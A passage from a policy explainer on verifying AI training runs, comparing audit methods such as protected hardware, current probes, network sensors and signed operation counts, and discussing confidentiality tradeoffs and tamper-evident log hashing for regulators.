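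| Check | What someone outside the company sees | What can stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with all inputs | Parameters, tokens, chip-hours, utilisation | Weights, code, training data |
| Cloud company's statement | Chip types, hours, network set-up | The model's design and token count |
| Re-running segments openly | Full copies of the model, with code and data for the chosen steps | Data from the other steps |
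| Re-running inside protected hardware | Whether each segment matches | Weights, code, training data |
| Current probe | When and how the chip draws current | Weights, code, training data |
| Network sensor | Potentially all data the chips exchange | Little, unless the device analyses the data itself |
| Signed operation count | The total, and possibly the count per chip | Weights, code, training data |

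Re-running segments openly gives an auditor strong evidence but also exposes the model to theft. Protected hardware reduces that risk, but everyone then has to trust the hardware. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* warns that an attacker who compromises the system that issues certificates can produce valid ones for a manipulated run. Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid the problem by proving that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs. According to *OVIG*, they are still too expensive and too hard to use for routine training of large models.

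The monitoring equipment can also put the provider at risk. A device with access to a chip's memory could leak the provider's model, and one that can switch chips off gives whoever controls it power over the provider. Petrie and Aarne therefore want an open design that outsiders can inspect, and software updates that take effect only if several parties approve them. Baker and colleagues would limit verification to very large computing projects, partly to spare smaller developers this intrusion.

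Another compromise is to limit when the regulator can see detailed logs. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could keep them, much as an aircraft carries a flight recorder, until an incident gives the regulator a reason to open them. Or the regulator could receive them after a delay, when the techniques in them are no longer new.

A provider could adopt a simple version of this today. Each week during training, it could hash its logs and checkpoints and deposit the hashes with an auditor. The hashes reveal nothing about the model and take up almost no space. If the AI Office asked for the logs two years later, the provider could show that nobody had changed them since the week they were made. That wouldn't prove the original entries were true, but anyone who wanted to falsify the record would have had to start during training, before knowing which parts a regulator would ask about.
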